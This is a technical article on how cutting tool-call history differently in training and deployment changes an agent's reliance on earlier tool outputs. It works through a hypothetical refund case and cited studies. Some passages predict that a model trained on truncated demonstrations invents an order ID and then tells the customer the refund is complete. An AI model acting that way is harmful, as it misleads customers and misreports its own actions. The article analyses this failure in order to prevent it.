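# Train-test mismatch in agentic fine-tuning: how truncated tool-call history affects reliance on earlier tool outputs

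## What does a tool-using model see during training and in use?

A tool-using language model, often called an agent, can request actions from other software, such as a database lookup, a web search or a payment. The surrounding program adds the result of each request to the text the model reads before it writes its next step. Long tasks therefore produce long inputs, which cost money to process and can exceed the model's input limit, so developers cut old material. They may do this during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on examples of the task), during use, or both. Train-test mismatch occurs when they don't cut the text the same way in training and in use.

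The main concern is how the model reuses earlier tool outputs. A model trained on truncated histories may never have learned to use an identifier from twenty steps earlier, while one trained on complete histories may depend on an identifier that truncation has removed.

A trajectory is the full record of one task: the request, the model's reasoning and tool calls, the tool outputs and the final answer. In *PACT*, a training method for tool-using agents, Du, Luo and colleagues (2026) write $\tau$ for the part after the request, a repeated cycle of reasoning, tool call and tool output that ends when the model gives its final answer. The context consists of the tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) that the model can read when it produces its next token. In the simplest set-up, the context is the instructions plus the whole trajectory so far.

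### One refund, call by call

In a hypothetical case, a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a replacement, or a refund if the shop has none left. The model handling her request makes five tool calls.

| What the context holds before the call | The call |
|---|---|
| Instructions, tool definitions, the customer's request | 1. Find the order by e-mail address |
| The above, call 1 and output 1: order ID 7F-20931, product K12 | 2. Get the returns policy for kitchen goods |
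| The above, call 2 and output 2: refund or replacement within 30 days | 3. Check the stock of product K12 |
| The above, call 3 and output 3: none in stock; then the model's offer of a refund and the customer's acceptance | 4. Get the payment method by e-mail address |
| The above, call 4 and output 4: paid by card, refundable | 5. Refund order 7F-20931 |

Each row also includes any reasoning the model wrote. If this reasoning never repeats the order ID, then at the time of the refund the ID appears only in output 1, four outputs back. The product code K12 appears in two places because call 3 copied it.

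Hugging Face's *Tool use* guide explains that the model only requests these calls. The application executes each one and appends both the call and its result to a list of messages, each labelled with a role such as user, assistant or tool. A chat template then turns the list into one long string of tokens, with special markers where each turn begins and ends. The Qwen templates in *Multi-turn Rollout Support*, from the open-source reinforcement learning library verl, put a tool result inside a user turn, between a pair of tags. The order ID therefore reaches the model as ordinary tokens in a sequence, and if those tokens are missing, the model can't get the ID from anywhere else in its input.

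The template is a small program that runs before every model call, and some templates delete parts of older messages. Two developers with identical message lists but different templates can therefore give their models different contexts without intending to.

### What training optimises

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict the tokens of recorded example trajectories. At each position the model reads everything before it and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token in the record:

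$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{n \in \mathcal{M}} \log \pi_\theta(h_n \mid x, h_{<n})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $h$ is the recorded trajectory and $\pi_\theta$ is the model. The loss mask $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of token positions included in the loss, and Du and colleagues put only the model's own tokens in it. Tool outputs stay in $h_{<n}$, so the model still conditions every later prediction on them.

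Tool-output tokens are left out of $\mathcal{M}$ because, in use, the shop's database supplies the order ID and the model never has to guess it. NVIDIA's *Multi-Turn Agent (Tool-Calling) SFT with NeMo AutoModel*, a guide to the company's training library, gives every user and tool token the label −100, which excludes it from the loss. In the guide's sample conversation, 127 of 502 tokens count towards the loss. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* can train on assistant messages only, but this option is off by default, and on an ordinary conversational dataset the trainer then computes the loss over the full sequence.

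The string 7F-20931 occurs twice in the refund trajectory, in output 1 and in call 5. Only the occurrence in call 5 contributes to the loss, and the model predicts it there with output 1 in its context.

Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the recorded example with the model's own attempts, called rollouts, and a reward for good outcomes. One widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares the rewards within the group. Suppose that two of four rollouts refund the right order and earn 1, while two fail and earn 0. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives the successes an "advantage" of +1 and the failures −1. The update then makes the tokens of the successful rollouts more likely and those of the failed ones less likely. It works through the ratio

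$$r_n = \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_n \mid x, \tau_{<n})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau_n \mid x, \tau_{<n})}$$

between the new and the old probability of each token, and it clips that ratio so that one update has little incentive to move the model far. Tool outputs usually sit outside the loss here too. Both probabilities depend on what stands to the right of the bar, so whoever writes the training code has to choose that context. It need not be the one the model had when it wrote the token.

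### A loss mask is not a cut

A loss mask determines which tokens the model learns to write, while history truncation removes part of the earlier trajectory from the context, so the model cannot read it. "Observation masking" is the common name for replacing old tool outputs with a short placeholder, which is a form of truncation rather than loss masking.

Prime Intellect, which publishes an open training library, gives an example of a loss mask for a four-message conversation. The setting [0, 0, 0, 1] trains only the final assistant turn "while retaining the full context", and leaves the token sequence unchanged. The data loader in NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.datasets.llm.agent_chat* has two separate switches for the model's reasoning, one that keeps it in the prompt but excludes it from the loss and another that deletes earlier reasoning from the prompt.

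To tell whether a setting changes the model's input or only its training loss, one can freeze the weights, change the setting, and recompute the probability of the refund call. Truncation can change this probability because it removes part of the input, but a loss mask cannot, since it leaves the input the same.

### Ways of losing history

Training programs often set a sequence-length limit, which caps the number of tokens in an example. Hugging Face's trainer keeps the first 1,024 tokens by default. If the refund trajectory runs to 1,500 tokens, with the order lookup near token 400 and the refund near token 1,400, this limit keeps the ID but cuts the call that needs it, so the model gets no practice issuing this refund. Hugging Face is retiring an option that cuts from the start instead. With that option, the model would be trained to predict the refund call after the ID it must reproduce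 had been removed.

NVIDIA's recipes set the limit at 4,096 tokens for a dataset of function-calling conversations and at 8,192 for longer coding sessions. The library leaves truncation off by default, and unless the user turns it on, examples longer than the limit stay whole. The configured limit is therefore weak evidence of what a model read during training.

NVIDIA's loader can instead discard the oldest exchanges until the example fits, keeping any system message at the start, the tool definitions and the final exchange. This is meant to protect the last answer, which a plain token limit usually cuts off. The loader cuts only where a user message begins. In the refund case the customer wrote twice, so the loader would drop the whole first exchange, including the complaint, calls 1 to 3 and the order ID. The example would then contain her acceptance of the refund, the payment check, and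 a refund call with no visible source for its order ID. If she had written only once, the loader would have had nowhere to cut, and the ID would have stayed.

Other systems use a rolling history window. *Agent World Model* (2026), which trains agents by RL in synthetic environments, describes a window that keeps the most recent $w$ observations and the actions between them. In the refund case, the ID is gone by call 5 if the window holds three tool outputs, but is still there if it holds four. Because the window drops the whole turn, the model also can't see that it looked up the order.

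**Observation masking** keeps every call and all the reasoning, and removes only old outputs. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) defines it with a window of $M$ turns, and uses $M = 10$ in its main experiments. When the model writes turn $t$, it can still read the outputs of turns $t - M$ to $t - 1$ in full. A short note that some lines are missing replaces each older output. Outputs are an obvious target because they are long. In the paper's preliminary experiments with SWE-agent, a program that lets a model repair software, they made up around 84% of the tokens in an average turn.

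Once output 1 falls outside the window, the model can no longer see the order ID, but it can still see the product code because call 3 repeats it. The first call is also still visible, including the e-mail address, so the model can infer that it once had the order and could look it up again.

Anthropic's *Context editing* documentation describes the same operation as a service for developers building on its Claude models. By default, it starts when the input passes 100,000 tokens. It keeps the three most recent tool uses with their results and clears older results, but leaves the older calls visible. The refund above is too short to reach that threshold. In a session long enough to reach it, the result containing the ID would be cleared because it is the fourth most recent. Developers can exempt tools by name, so the shop could protect its order lookup.

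**Removing earlier reasoning.** Many reasoning models write out their thinking before each call, and some chat templates delete it afterwards. The Qwen3 template removes all reasoning before the last user message, according to verl. In the refund case, the reasoning from calls 1 to 3 disappears when the customer accepts the refund. The order ID survives because output 1 is untouched. It would be lost only if another cut had already removed every copy except a note in the reasoning. Reasoning that is kept can dominate the token budget, as *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) points out, and many multi-turn datasets leave it out from the beginning.

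Defaults differ even among one company's models. Anthropic keeps the thinking from all turns for its newer models, but only from the last turn for several older ones. Upgrading the model can therefore change the history it receives, even if the application's own code stays the same.

Summarising replaces older turns with a short text written by a language model. The version that Lindenbauer and colleagues tested summarises 21 turns at a time and keeps the latest ten unchanged. Anthropic offers a version that replaces the entire message history, and lists tasks that need precise recall of early details, or exact state across many variables, among its less suitable uses. An order ID is one such detail, and it survives only if the summary copies it exactly. A summary that says "The customer's kettle order was found" is accurate but lacks the ID needed for the refund.

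### Four combinations

Training and deployment can each keep the full history or truncate it, which gives four cases. The table assumes that truncation removes output 1 before the refund.

| | Deployment keeps the full history | Deployment truncates |
|---|---|---|
| **Training on full histories** | Matched. The model learns to issue refunds with the ID in its context, and finds it there. | Mismatched. The model learns with the ID in its context, and has to act without it. |
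| **Training on truncated histories** | Mismatched. The model learns without the ID in its context, and now it is there. | Matched, provided both apply the same rule. |

The proviso in the last cell matters when training and deployment both truncate the history but keep different amounts of it. If a builder trains with a window of ten outputs and deploys with a window of three, the ID for this refund is in the model's context during training but missing in use.

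*Agent World Model* warns that many RL programs optimise the model on complete histories, while the software that later runs the agent cuts them (the upper right cell). This mismatch can also arise by accident. Anthropic's service cuts the history on the server just before the prompt reaches the model, while the developer's own program keeps storing the unmodified conversation. The stored logs therefore contain more than the model could read, and anyone who fine-tunes a model on them without reapplying the cut trains it on full histories.

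The case in the lower left cell can arise when the training limit is short and the deployment context is long. A model fine-tuned on examples of at most 8,192 tokens may be deployed with a context of 256,000 tokens, the size that Lindenbauer and colleagues used for one of their models, Qwen3-Coder.

The same four cases arise with reasoning. By default, verl keeps the full reasoning in both rollouts and the update, so the two match. According to its documentation, both then differ from production wherever the model's standard template strips past reasoning. verl also has a setting that applies the production template during rollouts instead.

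RL can introduce a context mismatch during training, before the model is deployed. *RTPO* (2026) describes systems that shorten the history while the model generates its rollout, then compute the update on the whole trajectory joined into one sequence. The update in effect adjusts the probability of the refund call given a lookup result that the model did not have when it made the call. The gap tends to widen in later turns, because more of the history has been cut by then. Some programs instead split a trajectory into one training sample per turn, as Agent Lightning's *Adopting the Trajectory Level Aggregation for Faster Training* (2025) explains, though how much this helps and what drawbacks it has are questions of training design.

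### Measuring reliance

None of these four labels shows whether a model uses an earlier tool output, which has to be measured. Reliance here means how much the model's next action changes when an earlier tool output is removed or altered and the rest of the context stays the same.

Zhang and Sun (2026), in *AGORA*, a method for shortening agents' histories, needed something very close to this in order to learn which past steps are safe to drop. For a given decision and a given past step, they asked the model for its next action eight times: four times with the full trajectory and four times without that step. They put the answers into a standard form, paired them, and recorded the share of pairs that differed:

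$$y_i = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{k=1}^{4} \mathbb{I}[a_k^{\star} \neq a'_k]$$

Here $a_k^{\star}$ is an action chosen with the step present, and $a'_k$ is one chosen without it. A score of 0 means that removing the step changed the action in none of the pairs, and a score of 1 means that it changed the action in all of them. The score was computed for 21,523 combinations of decision and past step, drawn from 1,244 trajectories.

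For the refund, the procedure should give the order lookup a high score. The model refunds 7F-20931 when output 1 is present, but has to search again, ask the customer or invent a number when it is missing. The returns policy would probably score near 0 for this call. But Zhang and Sun remove the call together with its output, so their score doesn't measure reliance on the output alone. They also sample with some randomness, so two answers can differ even when the missing step was irrelevant. Comparing two batches drawn from the same full history would show how much of the score is noise.

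Altering an output instead of deleting it tests where the model gets its information. If the ID in output 1 is changed to 7F-88146 and the model refunds that order, it is reading output 1. If it still refunds the original order, it found the ID elsewhere, perhaps in its own earlier reasoning, and deleting output 1 might have done no harm.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, ran an experiment of this type on a small file system whose files can be locked or unlocked. They took 150 saved decision points per model and continued each one in two versions, identical except that one included a new message announcing that the lock on a particular file had just switched. Their score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the model's decision to move the file follows the new state of the lock. Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 when it acted without reasoning first but had its earlier notes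 in the context. It hardly responded to the announcement even though the message was in its context, so keeping an output in the history makes reliance possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Both teams measured models whose weights stayed fixed, so the results describe how those models use their histories but not how they learned to. To find the effect of truncating histories during training, researchers would need to take the same measurements on two models trained identically except for the truncation.

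## Why would truncation during training change reliance on earlier tool outputs?

We can derive the effect of truncation on the training objective from standard information theory, and the derivation leads to predictions about reliance on earlier tool outputs. Most of the evidence on those predictions comes from analogous experiments in simulated control, question answering and summarisation. None of these experiments trains a tool-using model with and without truncation.

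### What a cut costs the best predictor

Let $h$ be the full history before an action $a$, and let $\phi(h)$ be what truncation leaves of it. Many histories can leave the same remainder $z$, and a model that reads only $z$ has to make the same prediction for all of them. The prediction with the lowest expected loss is the average over those histories, weighted by how often each occurs:

$$q^*(a \mid z) = \sum_{h:\,\phi(h)=z} p(h \mid z)\, p(a \mid h)$$

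In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), Weihs, Jain and colleagues proved this result, which they call policy averaging, for imitation learning, where a student learns to copy a teacher's actions. Their teacher acts on information the student can't observe, so the best imitator reproduces the teacher's average behaviour across all situations that look the same to the student. The proof assumes that the student can represent any policy based on its own observations and that training finds the best one.

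Truncation also raises the lowest loss that training can reach. With full histories the floor is the entropy $H(a \mid h)$, the uncertainty about the next action that remains when the model can read everything. With truncated histories it is $H(a \mid \phi(h))$. The difference is the conditional mutual information:

$$I(a; h \mid \phi(h)) = H(a \mid \phi(h)) - H(a \mid h)$$

This is how much information about the next action the full history would add to the truncated history. It is zero when the truncated history already determines the action. Otherwise, further training can't remove it, because the missing information isn't in the input.

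In the refund case, suppose that all of the shop's current order IDs begin with 7F-2 and end in four random digits. Once truncation removes output 1, all 10,000 possible IDs are equally likely, so the best prediction gives each a probability of 1/10,000. The loss on the ID in call 5 is then ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats (units of loss under the natural logarithm). The total is the same however the tokeniser splits the digits, because the losses on the pieces add up. With output 1 in the context, a model that gives the right ID a probability of 99% has a loss of 0.01 nats.

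The loss that truncation adds depends on what else remains in the context. If the model's reasoning repeats the ID and stays in the context, truncation adds no loss. If the missing output showed how the customer paid, and four in five customers pay by card, truncation adds only 0.5 nats. The model then learns to assume a card. That default is right 80% of the time, so a developer might take longer to notice it than an invented order ID.

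A real model can also get below the floor on its training data by memorising. If training repeats the same examples several times, the model may learn which order ID belongs to which e-mail address. This doesn't help it with customers who weren't in the training data.

### Histories that become one state

*RTPO* calls this merging state aliasing and examines its consequences for RL. For example, two histories might differ only in output 1, with the lookup returning 7F-20931 in one and 7F-24410 in the other. After truncation they are the same input, so the model has to treat them alike, even though they require different refunds. The best policy that reads only the truncated history can therefore get less reward than the best policy that reads the full history. Aliasing does no harm when the merged histories require the same action, and little harm when the model can easily recover the missing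 fact, as it can here with a second lookup.

An example from Weihs and colleagues separates the reward an agent loses by missing information from the reward it loses by imitating someone who had that information. The agent faces four doors, three of them unlocked. One of the unlocked doors has a reward of 2 behind it, and the other two each have a penalty of 2. The fourth door has a reward of 1, but it opens only with a code that the agent has to find by trial and error.

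| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Teacher who knows where the reward of 2 is | 2 |
| Best policy without that knowledge: learn the code | 1 |
| Student that imitates the teacher | −2/3 |

The student loses 1 from missing information and a further 1.67 from imitating the informed teacher. The second loss arises because the student learns to open one of the three unlocked doors at random. The teacher never needed the code, so none of its demonstrations use it. In the refund example, opening the coded door corresponds to looking up the order again.

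*RTPO* trains the model in the same context it had during the rollout. This removes the mismatch between rollout and update but leaves the aliasing in place. A control run suggests how much the aliasing can matter. When the rollouts used full histories instead, accuracy rose from 33.33% to 66.67% on AIME 2024 and from 26.67% to 70.00% on AIME 2025, two sets of competition mathematics problems. On the larger MATH500 set, it rose only from 86.20% to 86.60%. Each AIME set has only 30 problems. A full history also restores the model's earlier responses as well as the tool outputs, so the gain can't be attributed to the outputs alone.

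### Cutting the record or cutting the context

Suppose a developer records a person or a stronger model handling refunds, then truncates the recordings. The demonstrator read output 1, which the student can't see, but SFT still trains the student to write the demonstrator's ID. The lowest-loss response is a well-formed guess beginning 7F-2. The student gets no training signal to repeat the lookup, because the demonstrator never had a reason to. The student therefore learns that a refund call comes next and that its ID field holds a string in this format.

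The averaging result carries over to language models that learn from better-informed copies of themselves. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies a teacher that reads a reference solution the student doesn't see, and proves that the best student matches the teacher's average over the possible references. In the experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher continued partial solutions that had gone wrong. It recovered the correct answer in 77% of cases with the reference, compared with 37% for the student and 32% for a teacher given an unrelated reference. The teacher's advantage came from the hidden text, so the student can't copy it.

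The harm depends on whether the student can reconstruct the missing information. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such self-teaching methods, draws the same distinction. The offer of a refund implies that the shop had no stock, so removing the stock check does little harm, but the student cannot infer random digits from the text that remains. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024), which trains language-model agents on feedback from experts who can see hidden state, reports that an expert performs better the more hidden information it uses, but its actions become harder for the student to reproduce. In a two-dimensional navigation task, Weihs and colleagues found that students learned better policies from teachers whose view was closest to their own. This suggests truncating the demonstrator's history in the same way as the student's, so that the demonstrations would include the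 second lookup.

In RL, the model's context can be truncated while it acts, so it writes call 5 without seeing output 1 and its reward depends on the result. Guessing the ID succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, while a second lookup nearly always succeeds. Suppose one of four rollouts repeats the lookup and earns 1, while the other three guess and earn 0. Under GRPO, the repeated lookup gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each guess about −0.58, so the update makes repeating the lookup more likely. If truncation keeps the model's reasoning, training can also reinforce copying the ID into a note as soon as it appears. Truncation that drops whole turns would remove the note too.

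Reward can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. If all four rollouts guess and fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Prior SFT on truncated demonstrations makes this more likely because it has taught the model to refund straight away. Similarly, Weihs and colleagues argue that in the doors example, starting with imitation is strictly worse than RL from scratch, because the agent first has to unlearn choosing at random. The argument also assumes that the update uses the truncated context. *RTPO* shows that recomputing the probabilities on full histories biases the update.

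### Does work on hallucination test the guessing prediction?

Research on why fine-tuned models state falsehoods has tested similar predictions. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) start from the same averaging idea. A model that can't answer some of its training questions can still lower its loss by learning one "blind guess" that fits all of those questions on average. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two versions of a multiple-choice dataset. The target answers were spread evenly over A to D in one version, while in the other the targets for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, each model's predictions moved towards the mix of answers in its own unfamiliar training examples.

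The same team then trained two models on trivia questions, with some of the labels changed to "I don't know." When the changed labels were on unfamiliar questions, the model gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When the same number were on randomly chosen questions, the model's answers did not vary with familiarity. By analogy, a developer who truncates demonstrations could replace each unsupported refund call with a fresh lookup, but would have to do so where the ID is missing rather than at random.

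In their RL experiment, whether the models guessed or abstained depended on the reward for abstaining. A correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four options earned −1.75 on average. The models increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also earned −3, but increasingly abstained when it earned 0. Similarly, a refund agent that gets a reward of 0 both for a wrong refund and for asking the customer has no incentive to ask unless asking eventually leads to the right refund.

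In these experiments, the model's weights lacked the knowledge. Summarisation can be closer to truncation, because the information is missing from the input. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, used hospital discharge summaries by doctors, who often knew facts that were not in the notes given to the model. Two annotators with medical training marked the unsupported facts in 100 summaries, and the team removed or replaced them. Llama 2 70B produced 2.60 unsupported or wrong facts per summary after fine-tuning on the originals and 1.55 after fine-tuning on the cleaned versions. It left out about the same number of key facts in both cases (3.77 and 3.73). The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison used only 20 generated summaries per model, with standard deviations of 2.39 and 1.99.

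Results for news summaries are similar but uneven. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024), where "truncation" does not mean cutting histories, reports that dropping sentences from the target summaries if they contained names absent from the source article lowered the hallucination rate by 26.8% on the CNN dataset. On XSum, dropping the whole example worked better, but lowered the rate by only 3.3%.

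*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about assuming that fine-tuning teaches a model a general habit of answering without grounds. Such a habit is one possible explanation for why fine-tuning on new facts can make a model give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. To test this, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues taught models invented places and the countries they belong to. With a million place names that resembled real ones, accuracy on known facts fell by 39 percentage points. With random identifiers instead, it fell by between 0 and 4 points at every scale. A general habit of guessing should have done similar damage in both cases, so they attribute most of the forgetting to interference between similar names.

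This does not contradict Kang and colleagues, who found guessing on questions the model could not answer, because Kaplan and colleagues measured questions it could answer. Together, the results suggest that any guessing learned from truncated demonstrations would appear mainly when the context seems incomplete. Neither team removed a tool output from a history. A direct test could use a measure from *When2Call* (2025), a benchmark on when models should call tools. It counts a "parameter hallucination" when a model calls a tool instead of asking for required information that the request lacks.

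### A guess that later counts as evidence

Suppose the model has invented an ID and refunded order 7F-24410. The invented ID stays in the context for later steps. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why an imitator tends to treat such a guess as correct.

In their simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model then learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In those records every opened box contains the prize. When the model acts alone it picks a box at random, then predicts the prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. The correct probability is one half. The model has treated its own choice as if an informed expert had made it:

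$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid \text{do}(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The notation $\text{do}(a)$ marks an action that the model chose without the hidden information, which therefore says nothing about where the prize is.

Every refund call in the recorded data contains the right order ID, because the demonstrator had read it. Because the IDs in its training refunds are always correct, a model that makes one up may still treat it as reliable. It may tell the customer that her refund is complete and repeat the invented ID in the confirmation.

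Such errors can compound. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, where the best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The imitated expert chose the best machine in 60% of rounds. In one run, an imitator that took its own past choices as evidence picked the same bad machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. Two of its three runs settled on a wrong machine. When the calculation treated past choices as the imitator's own, all three runs ended mostly on the best machine. The simulation used exact probability calculations, not a neural network.

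This is an argument for keeping more history, since the problem disappears once the model can see what the expert saw. It does not require keeping everything, because the most recent part of a context can approximate the whole well if it is long enough, as Ortega and colleagues note. Informative feedback also limits the damage. For example, a payment system that returns "no such order" exposes the guess, which would go unnoticed if the system accepted any valid ID.

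Their remedy is to let the model act, then train it on what the expert would have done at that point. Recorded trajectories can't supply this, because they show only what followed the expert's own choices. DAgger, a well-known method, similarly asks the teacher to label situations that the student has reached. *RAIL* (2026), a study of teachers with privileged information, reports that DAgger improves on plain imitation but leaves the information mismatch unresolved. Both findings can hold, because labels on its own mistakes can teach a model not to trust its guesses, but a teacher that still reads output 1 will go on supplying IDs that the student has no way to know.

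### When the full history comes back

The table lists predictions for a model that receives the complete history after training. These predictions differ by training set-up and assume that truncation removed output 1 throughout training.

| What the model learned | Behaviour with the full history | Effect of changing the ID in output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| To guess, by SFT on demonstrations truncated afterwards | Sometimes guesses although the ID is visible | Changes the refund less often than in a model trained on full histories |
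| To look the order up again, by RL under truncation | Makes an unnecessary lookup, then refunds the right order | Little, since the model uses the newer result |
| To write the ID down, by RL under truncation | Refunds the right order from its note | None, if the change comes after the note |

Low reliance on output 1 can therefore mean different things in practice. A model that guesses the ID makes errors, one that looks it up again wastes a call, and one that keeps notes may lose nothing. A test that records only whether the action changed would give all three similar scores. To distinguish them, it would also have to record whether the refund was correct and where the ID came from.

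For SFT, we can predict the direction of the effect but not its size. Truncated examples contain no distant outputs, so they never penalise the model for reading one. The base model's general ability to copy text from far back may therefore survive fine-tuning largely intact. Training with a window of ten outputs also teaches the model to copy from anywhere within those ten, and this skill may extend to greater distances. If a full history is longer than any example in the fine-tuning data, poor performance could come from the length alone. *Agent World Model* ran a more direct comparison, under RL.

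### Longer histories and copied actions

Extra history can also teach an imitator a misleading pattern. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a car waiting at a red light. The recorded driver brakes at every time step until the light turns green, then accelerates. An imitator that reads several camera frames can infer the driver's previous action and predict that the driver will repeat it. This prediction is wrong only once per recording, when the driver switches pedals, but on the road the imitator would never set off. They expect the problem when successive expert actions are strongly correlated and the previous action is easy to recover from the history.

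Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots. The imitators received joint positions but not speeds, so a second observation gave them information that one alone lacked. With two observations, the imitators' actions were easier to predict from their own past actions than the expert's were, on all six robots. But the second observation still raised the average reward on five of them. On HalfCheetah it rose from −38 to 820, and on Walker2d from 363 to 592, where the expert scored 2,428. On Humanoid it fell slightly, from 587 to 565. When the imitator was trained to discard information about its previous action that did not help predict the next one, the Walker2d score rose to 1,296. The longer history was therefore useful, but copying past actions had kept the imitator from getting much of the benefit.

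For tool-using models, this suggests that the way the history is truncated matters. Observation masking leaves old calls in view for the model to copy, whereas a window of whole turns removes them. Fine-tuning with masking should therefore encourage more copying, at least on tasks where successive calls are similar, such as paging through search results. The refund task offers little to copy because its five calls are all different. This is also a prediction, and whether tool-using models repeat past actions still needs to be measured.

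### Full histories may train long-range use only weakly

The comparison so far assumes that a model trained on full histories learns to use them. *ACC* (Su, Fang and colleagues, 2026) questions this, arguing that ordinary SFT on agent trajectories has a "supervision blind spot". In a trajectory of $k$ turns, $k-1$ of the loss terms concern the next tool call, which usually depends on recent outputs. Only the last term concerns the final answer, which may need evidence from the whole trajectory. It adds that the learning signal from the answer weakens as it travels back through a long chain of turns.

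The point about proportions is plausible. In the refund's five calls, only the product code in call 3 and the order ID in call 5 come from an output other than the latest one. The point about the chain is weaker. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each new token can draw directly on any earlier token in the context, so the signal need not pass through the turns in between. SFT on full histories does reward copying the order ID from output 1, though it may do so rarely.

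Agent Context Compilation (ACC) turns agent trajectories into training examples that always require distant evidence. Su and colleagues took 10,802 trajectories from agents that searched the web, repaired software or queried databases. For each trajectory, they gathered the evidence in random order into a single context of up to 128,000 tokens. For the web and software tasks, they added distractors, such as search results that the agent had never opened. The model had to reason and answer without calling any tools.

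They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on these examples and tested it on two long-context benchmarks. In MRCR, the model has to pick out the right one of several similar passages in a long conversation, and in GraphWalks, it has to follow links through a large graph written out as text.

| Fine-tuning data | MRCR | GraphWalks |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 50.19 | 69.92 |
| Web search, ordinary agent SFT | 42.16 | 57.87 |
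| Web search, compiled | 58.33 | 44.75 |
| Web search, compiled without distractors | 54.99 | 58.46 |
| Software repair, compiled | 54.82 | 50.66 |
| Database queries, compiled | 56.44 | 75.50 |
| All three, compiled | 68.28 | 77.51 |

The full mixture gained 18.09 points on MRCR and 7.59 on GraphWalks, while ordinary SFT left the scores 8 and 12 points below the base model. Ordinary SFT on these trajectories seems to have damaged an ability the model already had, since missing supervision should leave an ability roughly unchanged. Su and colleagues instead regard the drop as confirmation of the blind spot.

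The remedy also had different effects on the two benchmarks. Compiling the search trajectories beat ordinary SFT by 16 points on MRCR but trailed it by 13 on GraphWalks. Without distractors, the GraphWalks scores were almost equal. Among the single sources, only the database trajectories improved GraphWalks scores, and Su and colleagues suggest that this is because relational tables resemble graphs. The kind of data may therefore explain much of the gain on that benchmark.

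Compiled examples also differ from ordinary ones in that they contain reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. That model scores higher than the base model on both benchmarks, so some of the improvement may come from imitating a better reasoner. It solved only about 10% of the software tasks unaided, and for those tasks Su and colleagues gave it the correct patch before it wrote the reasoning. It is therefore another demonstrator with information that the student lacks.

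Neither benchmark requires tool calls, so the gains don't show whether an ACC-trained agent would take an order ID from an old output. To isolate the blind spot, one could train two models on the same trajectories, in their original order and with the same written reasoning, computing the loss on every turn for one model and only on the final answer for the other. Changing an early tool output would then show which model relies on it more.

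## How can training reproduce the context used in deployment, and what does it cost?

The simplest way to train on a trajectory is flattened training, which joins it into one sequence and conditions every action on everything before it. If the deployment truncates the history, the developer instead has to train each action on the context that would remain after truncation.

Several teams have built training systems that reproduce the context used in deployment. Short derivations give both the distortion that flattened training causes in RL and the compute needed to avoid it. The experiments are weaker evidence because each system also changes something else, such as the training questions or how it assigns credit.

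### How flattened training distorts the RL update

GRPO's ratio of new to old token probabilities corrects for the difference between the updated model and the one that produced the rollouts. This works only if both probabilities refer to the context in which the model chose the token. With $h$ for the full history and $\phi(h)$ for the truncated one, *RTPO* contrasts the correct ratio with the flattened one:

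$$\rho_{\text{true}} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid \phi(h))}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid \phi(h))}, \qquad \rho_{\text{flat}} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid \phi(h))}$$

Before the first update, the old and new models are the same, so the true ratio is exactly 1. But the flattened ratio can already be far from 1, because its two probabilities come from different contexts.

This example reuses the four refund rollouts without output 1, where one repeats the lookup and three guess the ID. The probabilities below are made up and treat the choice of tool and the invented ID as one token each.

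| Token | Probability, truncated context | Probability, full history | Flattened ratio | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of the lookup tool | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.04 | +1.73 |
| An invented order ID | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | −0.58 |

The useful lookup gets 4% of its proper weight, because a model with the ID already in its context has little reason to look it up again. The invented ID gets no penalty, because GRPO clips the ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, and when the advantage is negative, a ratio below 0.8 stops the update from lowering the token's probability further. The effect is the same as if the model had already learned not to guess. The rest of the update adjusts the model's behaviour with the full history, and affects its behaviour with the truncated history only through the shared weights.

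The flattened ratio does estimate something. If $z = \phi(h)$ and $A(a)$ is the advantage of action $a$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid z)}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid z)}\, A(a)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h)}\left[A(a)\right]$$

provided that the old model gives every action some probability. The right-hand side is the expected advantage of a model that reads the full history for this call. The ratio is therefore biased if the deployment truncates, but would be the right weight for this call if the deployment restored the full history. Even then, clipping would discard most of the correction.

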